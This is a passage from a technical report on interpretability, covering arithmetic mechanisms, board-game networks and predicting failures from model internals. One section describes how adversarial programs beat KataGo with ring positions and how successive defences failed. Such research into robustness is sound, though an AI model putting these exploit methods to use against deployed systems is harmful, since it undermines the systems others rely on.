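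### One computation in several vocabularies

The three accounts may describe much the same computation. In the 36 + 59 example, suppose the rough path in Claude narrows the sum to 88–97 and the exact path computes the last digit as 5. Only one number in that range ends in 5, so the answer must be 95. The voting machine from the start of this report works the same way, combining band rules with last-digit rules.

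Circles can do this too. Give each candidate answer c the score cos(2π(95 − c)/T) on the circle with period T. The circle with period 10 then favours every number ending in 5, and the circle with period 100 favours numbers near 95. If all circles count equally, the scores are:

| Candidate | Period 10 | Period 100 | Periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
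| 94 or 96 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 85 or 105 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
| 90 or 100 | −1.00 | 0.95 | −0.05 |

The periods of 2 and 5 suppress the immediate neighbours, 94 and 96. None of the periods 2, 5 and 10 suppresses 85 or 105, because each divides evenly into 10. Most errors from a noisy machine of this kind should therefore be exactly 10 too high or too low.

Kantamneni and Tegmark report that when GPT-J answered an addition problem with a wrong number, the number was 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%. A set of voting rules would make the same mistakes if its rules for the last digit were reliable and its rules for the answer's approximate range were weak, so these errors don't show whether the model uses circles or rules. They are evidence against column addition with dropped carries, because sums with a carry were no more common among the answers that were 10 too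 low than among the other errors.

Both vocabularies can also describe the same neuron. A neuron that responds to the peaks of a wave with period 10 might fire for sums ending in 4, 5 or 6, and a labelling program would record a rule about last digits. A neuron that responds to the peak of a much longer wave fires for a range of sums. Many of the heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues labelled could therefore be the peaks of a few waves, but some could not. For example, a small set of waves poorly describes Claude's features for numbers that start with particular digits.

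A fit with waves will always return waves, just as Nikankin and colleagues' program could return only rules from its list.

### What would still separate the accounts

By the definition at the start of this report, a model runs an algorithm if a short description generates all of its rules. For Llama-3.1-8B, one candidate is: "On each of these six circles, add the positions of the two numbers. Then choose the answer that matches best on all six." If the model does this for every pair of numbers in some range, it runs an algorithm there, even if each neuron looks like a heuristic. If some rules apply only to some pairs, or count more for some pairs than for others, and no short description captures why, the model is using a heuristic ensemble.

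To find out whether the procedure covers every input, researchers can leave only the described mechanism working and see which sums fail. When Feucht and colleagues kept only the 28 neurons in layer 18, most of the newly wrong answers were sums of two large numbers. This suggests that they missed some neurons with long periods, which a small addition to the description would cover. If the failures had been scattered over unrelated pairs, a collection of special cases would be more likely. For GPT-J, the published figure is only an average, so the quarter of performance lost with the fitted waves could reflect either a slightly inaccurate fit or separate rules that waves don't describe.

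We can also test whether the parts combine in a fixed way, using the kind of measure that Zhong and colleagues used to tell the Clock from the Pizza. A pure Clock should favor 95 over other answers by the same margin for 36 + 59, 45 + 50 and 5 + 90. In the Pizza, the margin should vary in a regular way. In a heuristic ensemble, it should vary irregularly, depending on which rules apply.

Some irregularities have a simple cause. All three models Kantamneni and Tegmark studied do worse on larger numbers. In GPT-J, the final scores tilt slightly towards smaller answers on almost every sum. This bias explains why GPT-J gets large sums wrong more often and why its errors of 10 are more often too low than too high. A fixed bias like this is a fault in one procedure, like failing to carry in column addition, rather than a sign of missing rules.

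Kantamneni and Tegmark tested numbers only up to 99, while Nikankin and colleagues went up to 300. The difference matters because GPT-J's activity changes abruptly at 100, and Kantamneni and Tegmark think the model represents three-digit numbers differently. A model could use a few circles for small numbers and a messier mixture for larger ones, in which case both teams would be right about the range they tested.

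Reuse doesn't show that a capability is an algorithm, because a model can reuse an entry in a memorised table as widely as a procedure. Llama uses the same 28 neurons for months, days, hours and plain sums. But Claude also reuses a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9, which is a single entry in a memorised table. The feature becomes active in astronomical tables and academic citations whenever the next number depends on such a sum. The months result is more informative because the description predicted errors that the circle of twelve did not.

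Different models may also have learned different methods. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) trained models from scratch on addition and found that whether circles appear depends on how numbers are split into tokens. When an answer spans several tokens, the model has to compute each token as a sum modulo 1,000, which produces circles. When the answer is one token, several strategies work, and which representation appears depends on chance and on the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights in training. All the single-pass results above are for one-token answers, so we have no reason to expect one description to fit every model.

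For small sums in Llama-3.1-8B, the account based on circles is currently better than the one based on heuristics. It describes the central step with 28 neurons and six periods instead of a long list of labelled neurons, and it correctly predicted an unexpected failure. The helix fits multiplication and division less well, and nobody has shown that a short rule generates the heuristics for those operations.

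### When several algorithms pass the same test

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, give reasons to doubt that a good enough intervention would settle which description is right. They studied a standard way to test whether a network runs a given algorithm. The researcher writes down the algorithm's intermediate results and looks for a place in the network that holds each one. The researcher then copies the activity at that place from one run into another and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The share of swaps with the predicted result is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

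Their networks had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed simple logical functions. One was "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network could compute it by checking that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. It could also check for the first input without the second and for the second without the first, and accept either.

Méloux and colleagues used networks small enough to try every group of neurons as the location of each intermediate result. They tested only two candidate algorithms for "exclusive or", and the same trained network matched both perfectly, with several possible locations for each algorithm. Starting from circuits did not settle the question either, because several circuits reproduced the network's behaviour without error, and a single circuit allowed several consistent interpretations of its neurons.

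It isn't clear how far this result carries over to language models. "Exclusive or" has only four inputs, so a wrong algorithm has few chances to fail. Two-digit addition gives it many more, with 10,000 inputs and 100 million ordered pairs of runs to swap between. But a language model also has far more places to look for a match, and nobody can search them all. The result proves that more than one explanation can get a perfect score, but not how often a perfect score misleads people in practice.

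Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers could accept any explanation that predicts the network's behaviour or lets people control it, adopt stricter criteria, or require several independent kinds of evidence. For someone who cares about reliability, the first option is mostly enough. If two descriptions predict the same output on every input the system will meet, it doesn't matter which one is right. If they predict different outputs for some inputs, those are the inputs to test, as Feucht and colleagues did with the end of the year.

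### Mappings that can fit anything

An algorithm's intermediate result rarely sits in one neuron, so researchers train a mapping that finds it in a mixture of many. Denis Sutter and colleagues argued in 2025 that a flexible enough mapping can make almost any algorithm fit almost any network.

Suppose a model adds with circles and never computes a carry, but a researcher wants to show that it does column addition. The model's activity differs slightly for each of the 10,000 sums, so a very flexible mapping could identify the sum 37 + 45 from the activity, calculate that the units column carries a 1, and label the result as the model's carry. To pass the swap test, the mapping must also change the carry to 0, which in column addition would give 72. It can do this by inserting the model's activity for 30 + 42. The model then answers 72 and the mapping passes the test, even though only the mapping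 computed a carry.

Researchers usually respond by restricting the mapping. Feucht and colleagues allowed only linear mappings, which take weighted sums of the activity, and looked for each quantity in a space of at most 16 dimensions. Such a mapping can do little arithmetic of its own. But a model might store a quantity in a form that no linear mapping can find, and the researcher would then wrongly conclude that the quantity is absent.

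Transfer to a new task is a better safeguard. Feucht and colleagues trained probes for the circles on ordinary sums alone, then used them to change the model's answers about months, days and hours. There would be no reason to expect a mapping that had only memorised its training sums to work on questions about August.

Researchers can also run controls by fitting the same mapping to a network with random weights, or to an algorithm that the network is known not to run. If the score is still high, the mapping itself is producing it. Kantamneni and Tegmark used a shuffled helix as a control of this type.

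### Backup parts and opposite errors

Interventions can also make a part look less important than it is if another part can do the same job. Quirke and colleagues found this with some of the heads for subtraction. Ablating heads in pairs would reveal the problem, but GPT-J's 448 attention heads form about 100,000 pairs, before counting larger groups.

Leaving only one circuit working has the opposite weakness, because the circuit may be able to do the task alone even if the full model normally uses something else. Since the two tests err in different directions, a description is much more credible if it passes both. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026), which trained small models on modular arithmetic in several artificial languages, used both tests for this reason. It found that a few waves were both sufficient and necessary for the models to solve the task.

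The choice of measure can also change the conclusion. When Kantamneni and Tegmark fixed some of GPT-J's neurons at their average values, the right answer's score rose on average, but the share of correct answers fell. They suspect that the ablation raised the score a lot on some prompts and not at all on others. A researcher who had looked only at the average score would have concluded that those neurons made the model's answers worse.

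### Trying the methods on known answers

Researchers can't check a description of how Llama works against the true mechanism, because that mechanism is unknown. They can instead test their methods on networks whose mechanisms are known. The benchmark InterpBench provides small transformers trained to contain particular circuits, so researchers can score whether a method finds the right circuit.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) uses ordinary language models, including GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that used MIB. In one half of the competition, entrants had to find circuits for tasks such as two-digit arithmetic. Nobody knows the true circuits in these models, so the main score measures how closely a proposed circuit's behaviour matches the full model's, with 0 being a perfect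 match.

The two kinds of benchmark don't always favour the same method. These are the results for three versions of a fast method that estimates how much each connection matters:

| Version | Planted circuits (higher is better) | Match to GPT-2 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic, with average activity | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Refined at the input | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Refined at internal activity | 0.81 | 0.03 |
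| Random choice | 0.44 | 0.75 |

The basic version did better than one of the refined versions at finding planted circuits, but its circuits behaved much less like GPT-2. The networks and tasks differ, so the comparison is loose, but it is still a reason not to treat a close match in behaviour as proof that a method has found the right parts. Arad and colleagues also found no clear winner among the competition's entries, because the ranking depended on which score was used.

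The other half of the competition tested methods for finding intermediate results. The benchmark supplies an agreed algorithm, whose variables for a sum such as 12 + 9 include the carried 1. Methods can then be scored on how well they find the carry, but this assumes that the model has one. If Llama adds with circles, a low score could mean that the method is poor or that the variable isn't there. The one team that entered this half improved the scores with non-linear mappings. Given Sutter and colleagues' objection, it is hard to know how much of the gain came from finding real variables and how much from the mapping doing more of the computation itself.

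Researchers can also try a new tool on a mechanism that others have already studied. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* did this with the kind of tool that Anthropic used on Claude, a second network that imitates the model's MLP layers with simpler features. The mechanism is the one GPT-2 uses to continue "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. Earlier research had found neurons that favour years after the starting year and suppress years before it, whatever the starting year is.

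Goodfire's tool found features that favour later years. But the most influential one favoured high numbers almost regardless of the starting year, so it could promote 62 even when the starting year was 1790. Another was active only for starting years ending in 06 to 14. Taken alone, these features look like narrow heuristics, while the earlier neurons look more like a general comparison. This may be partly because Goodfire chose its features from a single prompt, the one with 1711. Either way, the same model can look more or less like a patchwork depending on the tool, so a claim that a capability is a patchwork needs support from more than one tool.

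### Before accepting a description

Someone who has to judge a proposed mechanism can ask these questions:

- Which rival description comes closest, and has anyone tested an input on which the two disagree?
- Does the model still do the task with only this mechanism working, and does it fail without it?
- How much of the model's performance is left unexplained, and do the unexplained cases share a pattern?
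- Did the researchers find every step, including the one that combines the parts?
- Is the mapping simple, does it work on inputs or tasks that it wasn't fitted to, and does it fail on shuffled data or an untrained network?
- Did the interventions work at close to normal strength?
- Has the method found the right answer in a network whose mechanism was already known?
- Which model, prompts and range of inputs does the description cover?

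## Applying the tests to networks that play board games

Board games require more complex abilities than addition, such as tracking a changing position or working out how an opponent will reply. But the rules are exact, so a program can check every move. People also know how to write programs that play these games, so researchers know what to look for if a network has learned an algorithm.

### A board that the network never saw

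In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a horizontal, vertical or diagonal line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour.

Othello-GPT is an eight-layer transformer trained only on lists of moves, without being shown the board or the rules. The version most researchers study was trained on random legal games, so it predicts which moves are legal, not which are good. Its top choice is illegal about 0.01% of the time.

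*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) recounts the early evidence that the network computes the state of the board. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a nonlinear probe for each square to predict from the network's activity whether the square was black, white or empty. The probes had an error rate of 1.7%, compared with 26.2% on an untrained network. Linear probes did no better than chance, but Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg then found that they do work if the squares are labeled "mine", "yours" and "empty", from the point of view of the player about to move.

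Interventions showed that the network uses this board. When researchers changed the network's activity so that a disc appeared to belong to the other player, it predicted moves that were legal on the altered board.

### Many local rules

In 2024, a team tried to find out how Othello-GPT computes the board. Their best guess was that it uses many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board.

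One rule applies when a player has just moved to A4, on the left edge, and B4 and C4 are occupied. The network then shifts its estimate of B4, C4 and D4 towards that player. This is often right, because a disc on A4 can trap the discs on B4 and C4 against one on D4. But the player may have moved to A4 to trap discs along the edge, in which case the discs on B4 and C4 keep their colours. The rule then shifts the estimate the wrong way, and the network needs more layers to represent the board correctly. In many games, the estimates for individual squares rise and fall from layer to layer, as we would expect if fallible rules were outweighing one another.

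The team also studied how the network uses the board to work out which moves are legal. A move to G1 is legal if, for example, F1 and E1 hold the opponent's discs and D1 holds the player's own. There are 1,036 patterns like this. In three of the later layers, the team found neurons that each respond to a few patterns, all of which make the same move legal. These neurons covered 75% of the patterns by a strict standard and 91% by a looser one. The total includes 76 patterns for moves to the four centre squares, which are full from the start, so coverage of the patterns that can occur in play may be higher. Switching off a pattern neuron in the middle layers lowered the probability of its move by only 1.5% on average, so the network doesn't depend on any one of them.

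One sentence describes the whole long list of patterns: "From an empty square, go in any direction over one or more of the opponent's discs until you reach one of your own." By the uniformity criterion, neurons that covered every pattern would count as a parallel form of that procedure. The rule about A4 is harder to classify. If the network has the same rough rule for every square and direction, a short sentence can describe those rules too, and the network runs an approximate algorithm. If each part of the board has its own rules, the network is a heuristic ensemble. The team favoured the heuristic ensemble view but could not rule out that the network also has one compact algorithm.

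Othello-GPT could hardly replay the game one move at a time, which is the obvious algorithm. A game can last 60 moves, and each update needs the finished board from the previous move. The network has only eight layers, and a board finished in a late layer can't feed into the early layers at the next move. The local rules may therefore reflect the network's architecture as much as what training tends to produce.

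A later student project looked for more exact rules, such as one that applies when two discs in a given direction must flip before the line reaches a disc of the other colour. It found mild evidence that single neurons don't implement these rules. Groups of neurons might still implement them, in which case researchers can't count the rules by counting neurons.

### Seven models with similar boards

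Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models, including GPT-2, Llama 2 and Mistral, on Othello. After training on the full set of synthetic games, every model chose an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time. The models' internal representations were also similar enough for a linear mapping to match one model's to another's. Yuan and Søgaard consider this much stronger evidence that language models learn the board than the earlier probes provided.

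After 2 million games, the Othello models still made illegal moves 8% to 17% of the time, although the game's rules fit in a few sentences. This error rate is weak evidence about how the models compute their moves. It would make sense if they were slowly collecting local rules, but networks can also form an algorithm slowly, as the one that learned modular addition did.

When the models had to produce two moves in a row, their error rate rose to between 3% and 6%. If they had made errors independently at the one-move rate, the figure would have been at most about 0.2%. The prompting might explain some of the gap, but a nearly perfect score on the next move doesn't guarantee one on the move after it.

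A network could produce an accurate internal board with one general procedure or with thousands of local rules that cover the games tested. To tell these apart, researchers need positions where the known local rules give the wrong answer, or where few of them apply. Vafa and colleagues' fine-tuning test on Othello also suggests that a network with an accurate board won't necessarily use it on new tasks.

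### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero, the strongest chess engine based on a neural network, normally combines its network with a separate program that searches through possible continuations. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network alone in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. The network chooses a move in a single pass and still has a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. The researchers wanted to know whether it computes future moves or only recognises promising patterns on the current board.

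In one of the chess puzzles, White wins by moving a knight to g6. Black has to take it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If the network computes this follow-up move, it should store important information about h4 before it chooses the knight move. The network is a transformer with one token per square, so researchers can test this by changing its activity at h4 alone.

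Jenner and colleagues took 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker network did not. For each puzzle, they altered the board slightly, in a way that changed the stronger network's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network. They then patched the stronger network's activity on the altered board into its run on the original board, one square at a time. On average, patching the square of the follow-up move in layer 10 had an effect equivalent to cutting the correct move's probability from 50% to 13%. Even the most influential of the 61 unrelated squares had less than a third of that effect, measured in log odds.

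They also found an attention head that often carries information from the square of the follow-up move back to the square of the first move. The head has 4,096 attention weights, one for each pair of squares, and setting the one between those two squares to zero did much more damage than setting all the others to zero. Other heads follow the moves of a particular piece, such as the knight, and the network seems to use them to compute what that piece could do after the follow-up move. A probe could identify the follow-up move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained network.

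This is strong evidence that the network looks ahead in these puzzles. But Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles where look-ahead was likely, and they don't claim that the network uses it in every position. They also studied only one line of play per puzzle, so they couldn't say whether the network compares alternatives.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found signs of look-ahead up to the seventh move, counting both players' moves, though the signal for the seventh was weak. When Cruz corrupted the squares that mattered for one winning line, the network often switched to another, which suggests that it considers more than one. The mechanism also varied with the type of position. The head that carries information back mattered most when the opponent's reply captured the piece that had just moved, and no single head mattered much when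 the reply went to a different square.

### Right answers that the network discards

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025, revised late 2026), Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek studied puzzles that the same network gets wrong. They worked out which move it would choose if it stopped at an intermediate layer. In 8,648 puzzles, it would have chosen the winning move at some intermediate layer, but its final output was a different move. Nearly half of these puzzles end in checkmate.

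The look-ahead still worked in these puzzles. The follow-up move's square still had an unusually large effect, and probes identified the follow-up move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles the network solved. Of the discarded solutions, 87% required the player to sacrifice material, and the network usually chose a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues concluded that late layers favour safe play and override the solution.

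To test this, they changed the activity in a late layer so that the network put less weight on the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong in this way. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 that it had failed before and failed 129 that it had solved before. But the changed network also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. Part of the benefit may therefore come from making the network play more aggressively in general, which helps with puzzles because many of the solutions are sacrifices.

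The training objective doesn't explain the errors. Training teaches the network to imitate the results of the search program, and when Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on these puzzles, it favoured the correct move in 99.4% of them. The preference for safety is probably sensible in most games, but it carries over to positions where it is wrong. Someone who predicted the network's moves from its look-ahead mechanism alone would have been wrong on thousands of puzzles.

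### Planning in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a grid with walls until every box is on a target. Boxes can't be pulled, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned the game by trial and error, without a built-in model of what its moves would do. The network is recurrent, meaning it runs the same layers repeatedly and can keep working on a plan before it moves.

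The researchers counted a network as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and uses them in choosing its actions. With linear probes on the network's activity, they could predict for each square whether the network would later push a box off it, and in which direction. Together these predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew from both ends, and the network sometimes replaced a blocked route with a longer one. The plans became more accurate when the researchers made the network stand still for five steps at the start.

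To test whether the plans affect behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long route. They edited the network's activity to mark the short route as unused and to point the first step towards the long one. These are the percentages of levels that the network then solved by the long route, for the layer where the edits worked best:

| | Edits from the probes | Random edits of similar size |
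|---|---|---|
| Route the player walks | 98.8 | 27.8 |
| Route the player pushes a box | 80.6 | 4.1 |

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how such a network builds its plans. Its activity consists of 96 grids, called channels, with one value for each square. In 59 of them, a high value means a box or the player will leave that square in a particular direction. Erasing what these channels had stored from earlier steps lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%.

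The weights extend each path about one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a path and erase it. If two directions compete at the same square, the stronger one suppresses the other. The network tends to choose shorter routes because they connect first.

The network had trained only on 10 × 10 grids. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, it solved a 40 × 40 level. One level is little evidence about large levels in general, but the result supports their explanation that long paths had been fading before they could connect.

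### Does learned look-ahead count as an algorithm?

Learned parts can still make up an algorithm, and the Sokoban network comes close to having one. It applies the same weights at every square, and a few sentences were enough to describe its procedure above. That description is incomplete because 21 channels have no clear role. The procedure can also fail on long paths, but that is a limit on its scope, and understanding the mechanism helped the researchers extend it.

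The case that the chess network uses a general algorithm is weaker. Nobody can yet write down its look-ahead procedure, and Cruz's results suggest that the procedure differs between types of position. The preference for safe play also competes with look-ahead in determining the output. At present, the network is best described as combining look-ahead with heuristics. Researchers would need to know how it combines them to predict its moves, and they understand this part least.

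### How superhuman Go programs lose

In Go, players place stones on a grid and try to surround territory. A connected group of stones stays on the board as long as it has a liberty, an empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest Go program whose code is public, plays far better than any human.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program purely to beat KataGo. The attacker could query KataGo's network but couldn't see its weights, and its training took about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's. It won 97.3% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough for KataGo to play well above human level. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour per move on good home hardware.

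The attacker doesn't play Go well, and human amateurs can beat it. It beats KataGo by creating a kind of position that KataGo misjudges. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, explains that the attacker builds a small group, KataGo surrounds it, and the attacker then surrounds KataGo's stones, which now form a large ring in danger of capture. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% until shortly before it loses the ring, often until the move before.

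A Go expert on the team learned the trick from game records and, without computer help, beat a top-ranked KataGo program in over 90% of games. Other people have used the trick against several other superhuman programs. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals used it, but Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited this weakness before.

### Why the defences failed

KataGo's developers began to include ring positions in its training in December 2022. This soon protected it from the original attacker, but not from new ones. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others by training new attackers against each defended program. The first row gives the original attack for comparison:

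| Program | Defence | Games lost to the attacker | Positions examined per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | None | 97% | 4,096 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Training on ring positions | 65% | 4,096 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Training on more such positions | 56% | 65,536 |
| Retrained KataGo | Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% | 65,536 |
| New program | A transformer in place of KataGo's type of network | 78% | 65,536 |

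The defences made attacks harder. One new attacker beat the program from the nine-round defence in 81% of games when the program examined 512 positions per move, but in only 4% when the program examined 4,096. The program also beat nearly all the attackers it had trained against. But the final attacker found another version of the ring, using about a quarter of the computing power that had gone into the defended program. The versions are so similar that a human player would find them equally hard to defend against.

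Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that doesn't use a ring. It exploits a rule against repeating earlier positions, and it won 91% of games against the December 2023 version of KataGo when KataGo searched 512 positions per move. KataGo receives information about this rule as an input, but its evaluation of these positions doesn't change when the rule does. The newest version they tested is from May 2024, so these results don't show how later versions would do.

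### What might go wrong inside

The network may misjudge rings because it counts liberties by passing information from stone to stone. This could count each liberty once along a chain with two ends, but a ring has no ends, so the count could go round and include the same liberties again. If a ring had three liberties, one lap in each direction would give six, and the group would look safer than it is. Large rings are so rare in ordinary games that training would hardly penalise this mistake.

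The fault would then be a general procedure with a limited scope, like column addition without carrying, which would explain why so many programs share the weakness. KataGo's developer suggested that its convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, might have learned such a local method. But the transformer failed too, so the cause can't be specific to convolutional networks.

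The network may instead use many overlapping heuristics to judge whether groups are safe, and these leave gaps in rare positions. The defences fit this explanation better. If training on rings had repaired a counting procedure, the repair should have worked for rings of every shape, but each round of training seems to have taught the network about some rings and not others. Both explanations could be true if the network has a faulty counting procedure and a patchwork of heuristics that corrects some of its errors.

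The evidence from inside the network is limited. Wang and colleagues compared two positions that differed by a single stone, which completed the ring in one and broke it in the other. The network's activity was similar up to layer 25, but a few channels in layer 26 differed sharply. Training on ring positions changed the same channels in a similar way. These results suggest which channels to study but don't show what they compute. If the counting explanation is right, researchers should be able to find a liberty count in the network and show that it is too high for closed rings but correct once a stone breaks them.

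The risk of relying on such a program depends on who chooses the positions it faces. Large rings almost never occur against ordinary opponents, so the weakness barely affects KataGo's average results, but an opponent who knows about it can create a ring in almost every game.

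## Predicting failures on new inputs from the model's internals

Tseng and colleagues found KataGo's remaining weaknesses by training new programs to attack it. This method takes a lot of computing power and finds only the failures that an attacker happens to reach. Predicting failures from a model's internal activity on inputs people already have would take less computing power. Most interpretability research explains behaviour that researchers have already seen, but since 2025 a few teams have tried to make such predictions.

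### Three rules for one set of brackets

The cleanest test uses networks that have learned different rules from the same data. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets, varying the number of layers and attention heads, the weight decay and the random seeds.

Two rules give the right answer on every training string. The counting rule accepts a string if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from the left, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones. The rules disagree only on strings that have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order. The training data contains no such strings, and Li and colleagues kept 1,000 of them for the test.

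One such string could be `())(()`. Adding 1 for each opening bracket and subtracting 1 for each closing bracket gives running totals of 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0. The counting rule accepts the string because the total ends at zero, but the nesting rule rejects it because the total drops below zero at the third bracket. Some networks behaved as if they used a cruder heuristic, which accepts any string that starts with an opening bracket. That heuristic also accepts this string, but it rejects `)(()`.

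| String | Type | Nesting rule | Counting rule | First-bracket heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(()())` | Familiar | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| `(()(` | Familiar | Reject | Reject | Accept |
| `())(()` | New | Reject | Accept | Accept |
| `)(()` | New | Reject | Accept | Reject |

All 270 networks classified at least 99% of familiar strings correctly. On the new strings, 66 networks accepted everything, exactly as the counting rule does. Another 28 rejected at least 90% of the new strings, which is close to what the nesting rule does, but only three rejected them all. Eighteen followed the first-bracket heuristic. Li and colleagues conclude that networks tend to settle on one rule or another, but the three-layer networks varied widely, and many of them fell between the rules.

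### A heuristic that appears only on new inputs

The first-bracket heuristic would get only about 75% of the familiar strings right, because it accepts half of the bad ones. The 18 networks that followed it on new strings must therefore have done something else on familiar ones.

All 18 networks had one layer and were trained without weight decay. Li and colleagues suspect that the heuristic is left over from early in training, and that the finished network suppresses it on familiar strings but not on new ones. Their suspicion is supported by the fact that many one-layer networks that ended up counting seem to have gone through a first-bracket stage.

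A simpler explanation also fits. A network could accept a string if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and starts with an opening one. This rule is right on every training string, since a properly nested string always starts with an opening bracket. All the new strings have equal numbers, so the rule's answer on them depends only on the first bracket. On this account the network has one unnecessary check, which weight decay would tend to remove, and it doesn't suppress anything.

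Under either explanation, accuracy on familiar strings would give no sign of the heuristic, however many strings a tester tried.

### Reading the rule from attention

Li and colleagues examined each network's attention heads to predict which rule it would follow. Each network classifies the string at a marker after the last bracket, so they recorded how much each head attended from that marker to every bracket. They looked for heads that distinguish the positions where the running total is below zero, which matter to the nesting rule but not to the counting rule.

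Many of the two-layer and three-layer networks had such heads. A head counted if it separated the below-zero positions from the rest on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contain both. Of the networks with such a head, 96% went on to reject more than half of the new strings. But only 68% of the networks that rejected more than half had such a head, so checking for one would miss the rest.

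A common measure for predictions like this is the AUC-ROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose a method gives scores of 0.9 and 0.6 to two networks that use nesting, and 0.7 and 0.2 to two that don't. The nesting network has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC-ROC is 0.75.

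On networks that Li and colleagues had held back, predictions from the attention heads had an AUC-ROC of 0.85, compared with 0.95 for predictions from the training settings alone (number of layers, number of heads and weight decay). The heads still added information to the settings. Among networks with the same number of layers and the same weight decay, those with such a head tended to follow the nesting rule more closely. When the held-back networks had a combination of layers and weight decay that was missing from the rest, the settings predicted hardly better than chance, at 0.54, while the heads reached 0.73.

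In the second experiment, which is a little closer to ordinary language, Li and colleagues studied 79 six-layer transformers that turn statements into questions, such as "My dog does like the ravens that do dance" into "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" Moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front always worked in training. The two rules differ on "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", where moving the first auxiliary gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?"

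Here the sign was an attention head in the first three layers that attends to the main auxiliary just before the question begins. Of the 79 networks, 59 had one. The published precision and recall imply that about 45 of those 59 mostly moved the main auxiliary in new sentences, as did about 8 of the 20 without one. So the head is informative (AUC-ROC 0.76), but someone who relied on it would be wrong about a quarter of the time.

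### When removing the sign improves the rule

An attention head that tracks how brackets nest looks like part of how the model applies the nesting rule. Li and colleagues tested this by making every head attend equally to all earlier symbols, which erases any pattern in its attention.

The result depended on the type of head. Some heads always attend to the below-zero positions. In networks with these heads, erasing the patterns made the networks follow the nesting rule less. Other heads switch, attending to the below-zero positions if the string's final total is below zero and to the remaining positions otherwise. Networks with switching heads also tended to follow the nesting rule, but erasing the patterns made them follow it more closely. The presence of switching heads therefore predicted rule-following even though their patterns reduced it. Ablating single heads gave the same result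 with smaller effects.

The reversal appears when Li and colleagues classify the heads by their behaviour on the new strings, which weakens the finding. A quarter of the heads that switch on familiar strings instead attend consistently to the below-zero positions on new ones. When Li and colleagues classified heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, which is all a forecaster would have, ablation tended to lower nesting accuracy for both types. In the question task, ablating the predictive heads changed the results by less than one percentage point. Li and colleagues accept that the reversal is not a general result and call it a "proof of existence".

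Their comparison of familiar and new strings matters more for the methods in earlier sections. Erasing the attention patterns lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but substantially changed accuracy on new strings. Across networks, the correlation between the two effects was 0.24, so the effect on familiar strings accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the effect on new ones. A researcher who had run the ablation only on familiar strings would have concluded that these patterns hardly matter. The two effects may differ because the networks have backup parts that can do the job on familiar strings but not on new ones.

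Faithfulness scores have the same weakness, because researchers nearly always measure them on the kind of input they used to find the circuit. A circuit that keeps 96% of performance on those inputs could leave out a part that the model needs on other inputs.

### Checking whether a model worked out the answer

Li and colleagues could learn what a sign means because they had hundreds of networks to compare. Someone deploying a language model usually has only one model and wants to know which of its answers to trust. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) studied this problem with Llama-3-8B-Instruct in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*.

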